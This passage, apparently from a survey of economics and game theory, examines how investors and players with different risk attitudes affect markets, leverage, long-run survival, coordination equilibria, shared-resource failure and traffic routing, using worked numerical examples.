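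Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, modelled this feedback. They made their financial institutions risk-neutral so that any apparent risk aversion must come from the limit. An institution near its limit behaves as if it were risk-averse, and more so the tighter the limit binds. Losses hit all the institutions at once, so to an outside observer they all seem to become more risk-averse at the same time. The only other traders are value investors, who buy more as prices fall.

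Whether the institutions calm the market or disturb it depends on their capital. In the paper's calibration, volatility would be 40 percent a year without them. When they have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and keep volatility below that level. As losses reduce their capital, volatility rises above 40 percent, and the paper's formula implies a peak of about 59 percent. Volatility returns to 40 percent only when the institutions have no capital left and no longer affect the market. In one simulation that applied the same shocks with and without the institutions, the price rose much further with them and then crashed harder.

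Danielsson and colleagues add that the feedback grows stronger as institutions become more alike in beliefs and behaviour. In their model, value investors steady prices because they face no limit and can buy when the others must sell. This is a strong theoretical argument for diversity, though it concerns diversity in rules and balance sheets more than in preferences.

*Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* (Samiri, 2024) studies a value-at-risk rule for banks whose borrowers sometimes default. The rule adds a risk premium to bank loans, which moves with the business cycle and amplifies shocks to the economy. Under certain circumstances, however, Samiri finds that the rule softens the effect of changing default rates on banks' balance sheets.

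### Fixed limits and who bears the risk

If the limit ignored volatility, the bank in the example above would still have to sell the first 380, but not the extra 320. *General Equilibrium Under Convex Portfolio Constraints and Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Abbot, 2018) examines such a limit in a market of CRRA investors, where no investor may hold stock worth more than a fixed multiple of her wealth.

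In the previous section's two-investor market, the bold investor had wealth of 100 and wanted 160 in stock. If stock holdings are capped at 120 percent of wealth, she can hold only 120, so the cautious investor must hold 80 instead of 40. The cautious investor will do this only if the ratio of risk premium to variance doubles, from 1.6 to 3.2. At that ratio the small third investor, who used to hold exactly her own wealth in stock, wants to hold twice her wealth, so the cap limits her too.

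Who gains depends on where the extra premium comes from. Suppose the interest rate falls and the return on stock stays the same. If we value each portfolio at its average return minus half the investor's risk aversion times its variance, the moderate investor gains, because she can now borrow at the lower rate to buy stock. The cautious investor is worse off. She earned much of her income by lending to the bold one, and now she lends less, at a lower rate, and carries risk she would rather have sold.

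Abbot solved a full version by computer, with risk aversion of 1.1 and 5 and the same cap of 120 percent. When the cap binds, the interest rate is lower and the reward per unit of risk is higher than without the cap. Share prices are higher over part of the range and lower when the economy is doing badly. Volatility is lower, as it was under Kogan and Uppal's borrowing limit, because less wealth changes hands. Less wealth also changes hands in the two-investor market, where a 20 percent fall leaves the bold investor with 47.5 percent of total wealth under the cap and 42.5 percent without it.

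A fixed borrowing limit tends to steady prices, while a limit that tightens when prices become volatile tends to make them more volatile. The two are easy to confuse because both restrain the same bold investors.

Abbot finds that with three types of investor, whose risk aversion is 1.1, 1.5 and 3, borrowing limits can bind for one group after another. As output falls, the boldest investors reach their limit first. Better returns then tempt the middle group to borrow, and they take on the boldest investors' role and its dangers. At some points their borrowing fully replaces what was lost, but when they reach the limit too, total leverage drops a second time.

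The cascade also bears on a dispute about whether leverage rises or falls in bad times. In Abbot's model, leverage mostly rises at first, then falls once the caps bind. The initial rise is consistent with Santos and Veronesi's model, where bold investors' debts rose relative to their wealth. Geanakoplos's example shows both a rise and a fall, because after the bad news the old buyers owe everything they own, while new buyers can borrow only 29 percent of the price.

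Abbot looked for the same pattern in American data from 1952 to 2017. Across all sectors together, when GDP grew faster, leverage also grew faster if share prices were low, but more slowly if they were high. This fits the model, assuming that bold investors are setting share prices when they are high. But share prices can be high for many other reasons. For non-financial corporations alone, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

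### How repayment and default move wealth

*The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models lenders rather than borrowers, tracking how wealth shifts between optimists and pessimists over thousands of periods. Everyone in the model has the same risk aversion. Optimists lend by buying risky bonds, and pessimists keep their money in cash. If the borrowers repay, wealth moves to the optimists, who then lend more at lower interest. If the borrowers default, the pessimists' share of wealth grows, lending shrinks and interest rates rise.

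In their numerical example, the lenders are risk-neutral and start with 47.5 percent of all wealth. They pay 0.69 for each promise to repay 1, an interest rate of 45 percent. Their share of wealth rises to 56.8 percent if the borrowers repay and falls to 31.2 percent if the borrowers default, in which case the lenders recover half of what they lent.

Datta and Sethi then let the chance of repayment depend on the amount of lending, reasoning that more spending makes the economy busier. They also added a little noise so that no belief ever disappears. The simulated economy alternated erratically between long spells of heavy lending with few defaults and long spells of stagnation with many defaults. A run of good luck could lift it out of stagnation by enriching the optimists.

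In this economy, everyone's loans become safer when bold lenders hold more of the wealth, whereas Geanakoplos worried that heavy borrowing makes a market fragile. The benefit comes directly from an assumption that the chance of a good outcome rises from about 30 to about 80 percent as lending grows. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates is an empirical question.

In a simpler version, Datta and Sethi fixed the true chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and checked what the investors who held the wealth after 5,000 periods believed that chance to be. The average belief, weighted by wealth, was 71 percent with risk-neutral investors, 81 percent with log utility and 88 percent with a risk aversion of 2. Wealth grows fastest for someone who has accurate beliefs and invests as a log-utility investor would. A little pessimism helps risk-neutral investors because they otherwise bet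 too much, and a little optimism helps very cautious investors because they otherwise bet too little. Success in a market is therefore poor evidence of accurate beliefs, since a mistaken belief can offset too much or too little appetite for risk. Datta and Sethi left populations with mixed risk preferences to future work, so their results don't show whether bold lenders would outgrow cautious ones with the same beliefs.

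## Theory: whether very risk-tolerant investors survive in the long run

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from what assets are worth must, on average, buy high and sell low, so they lose their money and leave the market. His argument concerns mistaken beliefs, but a similar one seems to apply to recklessness. If bold investors keep going broke, moderate ones should end up owning the market. This is roughly right about people who stake everything they have, but investors who are only somewhat bolder than average often outgrow everyone else.

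### A good bet, repeated

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Each dollar staked on heads returns $1.20 on average, so a risk-neutral gambler stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds her average wealth is 1.2^10, or about 6.2 times what she started with. But a single loss ruins her, so she has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.6^10) of ending with 1,024 times her money and a 99.4 percent chance of ending with nothing.

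If she stakes a fixed fraction f of her wealth instead, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. In the long run she wins about 60 percent of the rounds, so the growth rate of her wealth per round settles at

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, where her wealth grows by about 2 percent a round. Choosing the stake that maximises expected growth is called the Kelly rule, which *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces to a 1956 paper by John Kelly. The table gives wealth after ten rounds as a multiple of starting wealth, and the CRRA risk tolerance that would lead someone to choose each stake.

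| Share staked | Risk tolerance θ | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending with less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 37% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 37% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.59 | 0.71 | 62% |
| 100% | risk-neutral | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |

Someone who stakes half her wealth each round has higher average wealth than the Kelly gambler, but her wealth typically shrinks by about 3 percent a round. After a hundred rounds, for each dollar she started with, her median wealth is 3 cents and her average wealth is nearly $14,000. Wealth shrinks in the long run at any stake above about 39 percent. A CRRA gambler would stake that much only if her risk tolerance were above 2.

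The first row shows the stake of someone with a relative risk aversion of 7.5, the median that Calvet and colleagues estimated for Swedish households. Her stake is so far below the Kelly stake that a gambler with several times her risk tolerance would end up richer in the long run.

However, the investor whose wealth grows fastest is not necessarily the best off. The risk-neutral gambler took the gamble she preferred, even if she lost it. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a similar result for firms, by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a run of losses will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually, but its owners collect dividends until then.

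### When other investors set the odds

The coin game offers the same favourable odds however much anyone bets, but in a market the odds depend on what other people buy. Suppose investors can buy tickets that pay $1 on heads or $1 on tails. If each ticket costs 50 cents, someone who spends 60 percent of her wealth on heads tickets and 40 percent on tails tickets has made the Kelly bet, because her wealth rises by 20 percent on heads and falls by the same amount on tails. The Kelly rule in this market is to divide one's money in proportion to the true probabilities.

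Now suppose the Kelly investor has $100 and the only other investor, who also has $100, spends 90 percent on heads. If the price stayed at 50 cents, the second investor's wealth would average $116 after the toss. But together they spend $150 of their $200 on heads, which pushes the price of a heads ticket up to 75 cents. At that price, the second investor averages only $88 and the Kelly investor $112. The bolder bet no longer has the higher average because there are no other investors to keep the price at 50 cents.

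Blume and Eas​ley proved in 1992 that if all investors have the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, adds that if nobody maximises expected log wealth, the winner need not be the investor with the most accurate forecasts. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé studied investors who keep a fixed proportion of their wealth in each asset, and found that only one such rule, a version of Kelly's, is sure to survive from any starting point.

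If all investors save at the same rate, those with a risk tolerance of 1 have an advantage. Investors who are more cautious or bolder than that can be eliminated, even if they are perfectly rational.

### Why risk aversion can stop mattering

The result changes when investors choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. They find that only patience and beliefs then determine who survives. The reasoning has three steps:

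1. Each investor buys claims on future consumption until the last dollar she spends on each event adds the same expected utility. Two investors who face the same prices, and have the same beliefs and patience, therefore keep the same ratio between their marginal utilities (the value to each of one more dollar) whatever happens.
2. If total output stays within fixed bounds, neither investor's consumption can dwindle to nothing. Her marginal utility would rise without limit while the other's could not, and the ratio would change.
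3. If one investor is less patient, or keeps giving lower probabilities to what actually happens, the ratio drifts steadily against her and her consumption approaches zero.

Risk aversion affects only how fast one investor's consumption falls relative to the other's. Suppose that two investors start with equal consumption, but one is more impatient and discounts the future at a rate 1 percentage point a year higher. After a century, she consumes 37 percent as much as the other if both have a risk aversion of 1, and 78 percent as much if both have a risk aversion of 4.

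The bounds on output are essential. Suppose a bold investor with risk aversion of 1 and a cautious investor with risk aversion of 4 agree about everything and start with equal consumption. For the ratio of their marginal utilities to stay fixed, the bold investor's consumption must rise by about 4 percent whenever the cautious investor's rises by 1 percent. When the economy has grown tenfold, the bold investor consumes 90 percent of output, although the cautious investor's consumption has doubled. If the economy halves instead, the bold investor's share falls to 28 percent. Steady growth therefore favours the bold investor, but slowly, since tenfold growth takes more than a century at 2 percent a year.

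*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) covers the growing economy. It combines belief accuracy, patience and risk aversion into a survival index, and only the investor with the lowest index survives. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually disappear, but in the paper's calibrations this is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor with badly wrong beliefs can take over the market.

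Incomplete markets can also reverse the result. Blume and Easley describe optimists who bid up an asset's price so far that rational investors prefer to spend their money now and save too little to survive.

Other exceptions arise when risk aversion and the willingness to shift spending over time are separate traits, as they were for Gârleanu and Panageas. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* works through a 2020 model of this kind by Jaroslav Borovička, in which people with wrong beliefs can survive or even dominate. In one case, everyone spends the same fraction of wealth, so only portfolios matter. If nearly everyone has a risk aversion of 4 and holds stock equal to their wealth, a small investor's wealth grows fastest when she holds four times her wealth in stock. If she holds proportionally more stock than the others, her wealth grows faster than theirs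 until her holding reaches seven times her wealth. Holdings of four and seven times wealth correspond to risk tolerances of 1 and 1.75, close to the best and break-even levels in the coin game.

None of these theorems covers gamblers who stake everything, because the investors in them, like the CRRA investors described earlier, never knowingly risk ruin. The conclusion that attitudes to risk do not matter therefore applies only when all investors are risk-averse.

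### Profiting from risk that traders create themselves

Bold traders might also survive by making the market too risky for others to bet against them. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models two assets that pay the same certain dividend. One always costs 1, while the other is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. Noise traders, whose forecasts of that price are wrong by a random amount each period, trade with sophisticated investors who know the true distribution of prices. Everyone has the same CARA preferences and must sell after one period.

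Without noise traders, the second asset would also cost 1. With them, its price tomorrow depends on their mood tomorrow, so it is risky to own even though its dividends are certain. A sophisticated investor who sees it trading below 1 hesitates to buy much, because their mood may be even worse when she has to sell. If the standard deviation of the price doubles, she bets only a quarter as much on the same mispricing.

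Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset, so they collect more of the reward for bearing its risk. The risk they create deters sophisticated investors from trading enough to eliminate that reward. But their own buying raises the price they pay, and they tend to buy most when other noise traders are also buying, which is when a fall is most likely. De Long and colleagues find that moderately optimistic noise traders can earn more on average than sophisticated investors, but pessimistic or extremely optimistic ones cannot.

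These traders take more risk because they misjudge the asset, and underestimating its risk would have a similar effect to overestimating its return. A group's appetite for risk creates this kind of danger only if it changes unpredictably. In the ten-share market described earlier, a bold investor with a steady appetite for risk raised the price without making it less stable.

Sophisticated investors are better off with noise traders in the market, since they can still hold the safe asset and now have another investment opportunity. The arrival of noise traders lowers the price of the risky asset, so people who already own it lose. Noise traders do worse than they would by following the sophisticated investors' strategy, once their extra risk is counted. De Long and colleagues add that sophisticated investors can lose too if the amount of risky capital responds to its price.

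Higher average returns don't prove that noise traders survive. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that these traders might nearly always end up poor and only rarely become very rich, like a gambler who stakes everything. Blume and Easley point out in their 2008 survey that De Long and colleagues' model can't show whether noise traders survive, because it fixes their number in advance.

### Losing wealth without losing influence

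Friedman's argument also assumes that traders stop affecting prices once they have lost their money. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, show that traders may still affect prices after that.

In a 2004 draft of the paper, Kogan and colleagues consider a share that will pay something between 0 and 1, with larger payments more likely. If a log-utility investor owns everything, the share costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain. A second trader then buys claims on almost the whole payment if it is below 0.01, and on a tiny amount otherwise. A payment that small has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring, and on the paper's formulas her claims cost about 3 percent of all wealth. Yet the share's price relative to the bond falls from 0.50 to 0.25, because the first investor would now have almost nothing if the payment were that small,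 which makes the bond's protection very valuable. The price stays near 0.25 even if the second trader's wealth shrinks towards zero, as long as she concentrates on ever smaller and rarer payments.

But this trader is betting on disaster, while a bold investor does the opposite, and the difference also matters in the paper's full model. Suppose two log investors start with equal wealth in an economy that lasts 50 years, and one of them underestimates annual growth by 9 percentage points. If good and bad shocks cancel out, she has about 1 percent of the wealth after 25 years, but by the paper's formula the share price is still 8.5 percent lower than it would be without her. An optimist who overestimates growth by 9 points also falls to 1 percent of the wealth, but she raises the price by only 1 percent. More generally, the paper finds that strongly optimistic traders have no lasting effect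 on the price over long horizons.

Moderate optimists do better than accurate investors in this model because people spend nothing until the end, so they cannot make up for a cautious portfolio by saving more. Optimism can offset too much caution, as it did in Datta and Sethi's model. With a risk aversion of 5 and a standard deviation of annual growth of 18 percent, an optimist outgrows an accurate investor with the same preferences if she overestimates growth by less than 26 percentage points.

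In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) later let traders consume over time and used a stricter definition of price impact. With CRRA preferences, traders with worse forecasts neither survived nor affected prices in the long run. Both conclusions can fail if relative risk aversion has no upper limit. Ruined traders could therefore still influence prices, but this evidence gives more reason to worry about ruined pessimists than about ruined risk-takers.

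### Replacement and imitation

A market can contain bold traders indefinitely even if each of them soon fails. Suppose 1,000 gamblers stake everything each round on separate tosses of the 60–40 coin, while another 1,000 follow the Kelly rule. After ten rounds, about six of the first group still have money, and each has 1,024 times her starting wealth. A Kelly gambler who won all ten rounds would have 6.2 times her starting wealth. The six would be the richest of all the gamblers and would together own about 80 percent of the money.

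Anyone who studied only the people at the top of that list would conclude that staking everything is the best strategy, because the other 994 who tried it are missing. This mistake is called survivorship bias. The six are unlikely to last much longer, since the expected number of survivors falls below one by the fourteenth round. If all 1,000 had bet on the same toss each time, as investors exposed to the same crash effectively do, there would be a 99.4 percent chance of no survivors after ten rounds. Staking everything might still be best in a winner-take-all contest, which pays only the person who finishes first.

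If a newcomer with the same habits and starting wealth replaces each ruined gambler, there are always 1,000 people staking everything. About 400 of them go broke each round, and from the tenth round on, about six at any time have survived ten or more rounds. These gamblers persist as a group for as long as about 400 newcomers bring in new money each round.

Newcomers may also choose whom to copy, as a pension fund does when it picks a money manager. De Long and colleagues compare two rules for this choice. Under the first, newcomers copy whichever strategy recently earned more. If dividends are certain, noise traders then either take over or nearly disappear, depending on how many there are at the start. If dividends are risky, the expected share of noise traders never approaches zero, however slowly people switch. Under the second rule, newcomers copy the strategy that gave its users more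 utility, and noise traders dwindle to almost nothing because the risk they bore lowers their utility.

De Long and colleagues consider the first rule more plausible because many investors attribute high returns to skill. In the coin game, newcomers who compared average wealth would stake everything, while those who compared median wealth would follow the Kelly rule. Simulated competitions between risk types need a rule of this kind, and the choice of rule can determine which type wins.

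## Theory: coordination games and shared resources

Investors affect one another mainly through prices, while players in a game do so directly, because each player's payoff depends on what the others choose. Many games also have more than one equilibrium, so attitudes to risk can determine which one a population settles into.

### How a mixed population splits

The coordination game from the first section pays two A players 4 each and two B players 2 each. If one plays A and the other plays B, the A player gets 0 and the B player gets 3. Mohammadi and colleagues found that a mixed population can split, with the risk-seeking 30 percent (β = 2) playing A and the risk-averse 70 percent (β = −0.5) playing B.

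To see why neither group switches, let x be the share of the population playing A. Under the entropic measure, a player is indifferent between the two actions when the average of e^(β × payoff) is the same for both:

x·e^(4β) + (1 − x) = x·e^(3β) + (1 − x)·e^(2β)

At β = 2, the payoffs 0, 2, 3 and 4 count as 1, 55, 403 and 2,981. The chance of getting 4 outweighs almost everything else, so a risk-seeking player prefers A as soon as x exceeds about 0.02. At β = −0.5, the risk of getting 0 matters most, so a risk-averse player prefers A only if x exceeds about 0.88. In the split, x is 0.30, between the two thresholds. The table compares each type's certainty equivalents at that point with those of a risk-neutral player.

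| Player | Plays A if x exceeds | Value of A at x = 0.30 | Value of B at x = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (β = 2) | 0.02 | 3.40 | 2.54 |
| Risk-neutral (β = 0) | 0.67 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Risk-averse (β = −0.5) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 2.25 |

Under the split, players earn 1.97 on average, slightly less than the 2 they earn when everyone plays B. In 9 percent of pairs, both players choose A and each earns 2 more than if everyone played B. In 42 percent of pairs, the players choose differently and average 1.5, which is 0.5 less. Across all pairs, the mismatches lower the average payoff by 0.21, slightly more than the 0.18 that the matches on A add.

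Even the most risk-seeking player would rather have everyone play A, because that guarantees 4, the highest payoff in the game, and no gamble over the game's payoffs can be worth more. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by P. R. Neary, where a population also splits, but because the groups disagree about which action is better. Here the groups agree that everyone playing A is best, and they choose different actions only because their attitudes to risk differ.

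In the split, only the risk-seekers earn less than they would if everyone played B, and they prefer the split anyway. A risk-neutral newcomer would play B and earn as much as the cautious players. The average payoff is lowest, at about 1.92, when risk-seekers make up a sixth of the population. If they made up more than a third, pairs of A players would be common enough to push the average above 2. The split therefore lowers the average payoff only slightly compared with everyone playing B, though it falls far short of the best outcome.

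### Which equilibrium lasts

All three outcomes are equilibria, so something else has to determine where the population ends up. Mohammadi and colleagues let one randomly chosen player at a time reconsider her action. She usually picks the one she values more, but with a small probability she picks the other by mistake. Given enough time, mistakes can move the population from any equilibrium to any other. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in whichever equilibrium takes few mistakes to reach and many to leave. Game theorists call such an equilibrium stochastically stable.

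With 100 players, the fewest mistakes needed for each move are:

| Move | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|
| From everyone playing B to the split | 3 |
| From the split to everyone playing B | 28 |
| From everyone playing A to the split | 13 |
| From the split to everyone playing A | 58 |

Three mistaken A players make up 3 percent of the population, which is above the risk-seekers' threshold, so the other risk-seekers switch to A by choice. Reversing this takes 28 mistakes, because all but two of the 30 risk-seekers must play B at once before they stop preferring A. In both directions, it takes fewer mistakes to enter the split than to leave it, so the split is the only stochastically stable equilibrium.

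In a large population, the same reasoning gives a simple condition. Call the risk-seekers' share p, their threshold τ₁ and the cautious players' threshold τ₂. Starting from everyone playing B, a share τ₁ of the population must err to reach the split, and a share p − τ₁ must err to return. Starting from everyone playing A, the shares are 1 − τ₂ and τ₂ − p. The split wins if returning is harder in both cases, which means that

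2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1

In the example, p must lie between 0.04 and 0.76. No p satisfies the condition unless the two thresholds are more than half the population apart, so small differences in risk attitude are not enough. One group must also be strictly risk-seeking, though the other may be risk-neutral. A mixture of mildly and strongly risk-averse players would all end up playing B. This limits how far the result applies to people, since the surveys described earlier did not establish how many people like risk for its own sake. It is less of a limit for software agents, because their designer can set β to any value.

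Stochastic stability also describes behaviour over a very long run, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not estimate how long it takes. Suppose one choice in a hundred is a mistake. If everyone means to play B, three or more of the 100 players will be playing A about 8 percent of the time, so the population soon moves to the split. If everyone means to play A, the chance that 13 or more are playing B at any moment is about 3 in 100 billion. A group that has already reached the best outcome would therefore stay there in practice, even with this mix of risk attitudes.

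### When boldness leads to the best outcome

If everyone has the same risk attitude, only one threshold matters. Playing A is stochastically stable in a large population if the threshold is below one half, because reaching that outcome then takes fewer mistakes than leaving it. More risk-seeking players have lower thresholds. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) proves that whenever the best-paying equilibrium and the safest one differ, there is a cutoff for β above which a uniform population selects the best-paying equilibrium and below which it selects the safest.

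In the game above, the cutoff is about 0.28. A player at the cutoff values an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.54, compared with its expected value of 2, so the taste for risk does not have to be extreme. The result also holds if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer than those that lose less, though the cutoff then rises to about 0.42. Risk-seeking helps because players stay on B for fear of being the only one to play A. Risk-seekers give that possibility less weight, and when they all do, they all play A and the risk disappears.

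Risk attitudes make no difference to the long-run outcome when the best-paying action is also the safest, so boldness is useful only when the best outcome requires players to trust one another. Suppose two A players get 4 and two B players get 2, as before, but in a mixed pair the A player gets 1 and the B player gets 0. Then A's best and worst payoffs are both higher than B's, and a large enough population selects A at any β.

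This suggests a remedy for a population stuck on B, which is to make some of its members bolder. Mohammadi and colleagues start with 100 risk-neutral players, all playing B, and raise β to 2 for some of them. The effect depends on how many they change:

- With fewer than five, everyone playing B remains the stable outcome.
- With six to 32, the split becomes stable, and the average payoff drops below 2.
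- With 34 or more, everyone playing A becomes stable, and the average payoff doubles to 4.

Two outcomes tie when the attitudes of five or 33 of the 100 players are changed. Between those numbers, the players whose attitudes were changed lose out. If there are 17 of them, they average 0.68 each, while the other 83 average 2.17, slightly more than before.

Making a small group bolder does not help. Once its members play A, a higher β changes nothing, because the other players respond only to how many people play A. Changing more people does not help either if their β stays below the cutoff of 0.28. If 34 players are changed, a β of about 0.6 would be enough. Adding new risk-seekers takes more people than changing existing players, with 51 newcomers needed, because the original 100 remain and still need persuading.

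The 34 players soon switch to A, but the other 66 follow only when at least 67 people play A, which takes 33 simultaneous mistakes. Everyone playing A counts as the stable outcome because leaving it takes 34 mistakes, one more than reaching it. With a mistake rate of one in a hundred, the change would take longer than a lifetime. To bring it about sooner, a planner would have to switch 67 players to A, after which the rest would follow without any mistakes. Until then, the population would stay split, with an average payoff of about 2.01.

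### Sharing something that can break

In the coordination game, bold players can lead others to a better outcome because each player who chooses A makes A more attractive. With many shared resources, by contrast, each user makes the resource worse for everyone else. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, define a common-pool resource as one where what one person takes is no longer available to others and keeping people out is very costly. Fisheries and grazing land are the usual examples.

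In *Resource Sharing Games with Failures and Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes*, Hota, Garg and Sundaram add the possibility that the resource collapses. Each player chooses how much to invest in it. The probability of failure rises with total investment, X, and if the resource fails, everyone loses their investment. Players differ in loss aversion, k, which is the weight they give a loss relative to an equal gain. A player with k = 1 is risk-neutral in this game, while a player with k above 1 turns down a fair coin toss and one with k below 1 accepts it.

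In their simplest case, the resource fails with probability X. Suppose that a successful investment earns a profit equal to the amount invested. A player who invests x then expects a perceived payoff of

x × [(1 − X) − kX]

Her own investment is part of X, so investing more lowers the return on everything she has put in. She stops when x + X = 1/(1 + k), and she invests nothing if X is already above 1/(1 + k). The table compares three groups of three players.

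| Loss aversion of the three players | Investments | Chance of failure | Combined expected profit in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 0.125 each | 37.5% | 0.094 |
| 0.25, 1 and 1.75 | 0.367, 0.067 and 0 | 43.3% | 0.058 |
| 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.2 each | 60% | −0.12 |

The first two groups have the same average loss aversion, but the mixed group puts more strain on the resource. The bold player invests much more than a moderate one would, and the cautious player can't fully compensate because she can't invest less than zero. The bold player's investment also makes failure more likely for everyone, so the moderate player cuts her investment almost in half, and her expected profit drops from 0.031 to 0.009. Of the models so far, this is the clearest case of a risk-taker harming a moderate player.

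The general result is the same. Hota, Garg and Sundaram (2016), in *Fragility of the commons under prospect-theoretic risk attitudes*, find that differences in loss aversion make failure more likely than it would be among players with identical preferences. They use the value function from prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses. This function adds a second trait, diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. When players differ in this second trait, the 2014 version of the paper reports no clear trend, so the finding about loss aversion should not be extended to diversity in general.

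Whether diversity makes this resource more fragile also depends on whether the alternative is a group of moderates or a group of risk-takers. Hota and colleagues prove in the earlier paper that, for a given boldest player, the chance of failure is highest when everybody else is just as bold. This is the third group in the table, whose members expect to lose money but keep investing because losses bother them so little. Cautious players reduce the danger by staying out.

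The best use of the resource is similarly ambiguous. A planner who cared only about money would want a total investment of 0.25. Hota and colleagues' planner adds up perceived payoffs, and would let only the boldest player invest, since she minds losses least. In the mixed group, that player would then invest 0.40, a little less than the 0.433 the group invests without a planner. By that standard, most of the extra risk is efficient. But the moderate player gets nothing under this plan unless somebody compensates her.

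An obvious way to protect the resource is to tax its use. *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (Hota and Sundaram, 2018) shows that when returns fall as more people use the resource, as on a congested road, a higher tax never increases total use, whatever the mix of preferences. But when a resource becomes more valuable with use, as a file-sharing network does, a higher tax can lead people to use it more, because the higher return from greater use helps to cover the tax.

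Differences between players can also make them respond abruptly to a tax. In one of Hota and Sundaram's examples with two different players, total use declines smoothly until the tax reaches about 1.58 per unit invested. At that point one player leaves. The other invests more, but total use still drops at once from 0.56 to 0.47. A regulator who raised the tax in small steps would have little warning of this drop.

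### Drivers who dislike uncertainty

Roads are another shared resource, and drivers' caution can make them work less well. *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2014) studies drivers who choose a route by its average travel time plus a penalty for unpredictability. A small example shows how these choices can slow everyone down.

Suppose 100 drivers each choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway takes 30 minutes on average however many use it, but the time varies from day to day. The back road is predictable and takes 20 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each car on it. If nobody minds uncertainty, 50 drivers take each road and everyone averages 30 minutes. If every driver treats the motorway's unpredictability as equivalent to ten extra minutes, all 100 take the back road and the trip takes 40 minutes.

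If half the drivers instead ignore the uncertainty and the other half count it as 20 minutes, average caution is unchanged. But the bold drivers now take the motorway, leaving the back road to the cautious ones. Everyone's trip takes 30 minutes on average. The cautious drivers save ten minutes because the bold ones are willing to take the risk they avoid, much as a cautious investor gains by selling shares to a bold one.

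Cole, Lianeas and Nikolova (2017) ask in *When Does Diversity of User Preferences Improve Outcomes in Selfish Routing?* whether this kind of diversity helps drivers in general. It does not help on every road network. Suppose there are two routes, each with a narrow stretch that takes 0.2 minutes for each car using it and a wide stretch that always takes 24 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. A shortcut connects the two narrow stretches and bypasses both wide ones. Its travel time is unpredictable but averages two minutes.

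If all 100 drivers count the shortcut's uncertainty as 12 extra minutes, they all avoid it, split evenly between the two routes and take 34 minutes. Suppose instead that half are bold and ignore the uncertainty, while the other half are cautious and count it as 24 minutes. The bold drivers take the shortcut, which leads them through both narrow stretches, so each stretch carries 75 cars instead of 50. Their time falls to 32 minutes, but the cautious drivers' time rises to 39, and the average rises to 35.5.

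Whether bold drivers help or harm other drivers depends on whether the risky road takes them out of the others' way or puts them in it. The fragile resource and the ten-share market differ in a similar way, because a bold player's extra investment in the resource endangers everybody's stake, while a bold investor in the market took on risk that others wanted to sell.

### Games with no equilibrium

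Every game so far has had at least one equilibrium. Any game with finitely many players and actions has one if the players maximise their average payoffs and can choose at random between actions. If players have other goals, an equilibrium may not exist. Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou examined this problem in 2010.

A driver can pay $2 for parking or risk a $10 fine. An inspector would rather stay at home if the driver pays and check if she doesn't. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one of the two always wants to change. If the driver cares only about her average cost, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise. The inspector checks 20 percent of the time, so not paying also costs $2 on average and the driver is indifferent between paying and not paying. She pays just often enough to make the inspector indifferent too.

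Now suppose the driver minimises her average cost plus a tenth of its variance. She is indifferent between paying and not paying when the inspector checks about 10.6 percent of the time. Not paying then costs $1.06 on average, and the variance adds a penalty of 0.94, for a total of 2. But tossing a coin between the two options scores about 2.02, which is worse than either. The coin adds variance because it decides between options with different average costs. So the driver never wants to randomise. She picks one option for certain, the inspector responds, she changes her mind, and they never reach a point where both would stop.

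The driver might still randomise if the two options had the same average cost and the same variance, but in this game they never do. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (2015) proves that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether such a game has an equilibrium when just two players judge their options by average cost plus a multiple of the variance or standard deviation. Roughly, this means that no known method answers the question quickly for every large game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

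The trouble comes from the formula and does not affect every risk-averse player. Ranking gambles by the entropic measure amounts to ranking them by the average of e^(β × payoff), and an average does not penalise the coin toss itself. Players with entropic preferences therefore always have an equilibrium in games like this one, which is a practical reason to prefer that measure when designing software agents. The equilibrium may not be unique, as the coordination game shows. The fragile resource has only one equilibrium under Hota and colleagues' assumptions, but *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* (Pelekis, Promponas and colleagues, 2021) leaves open how many there are with several such resources.

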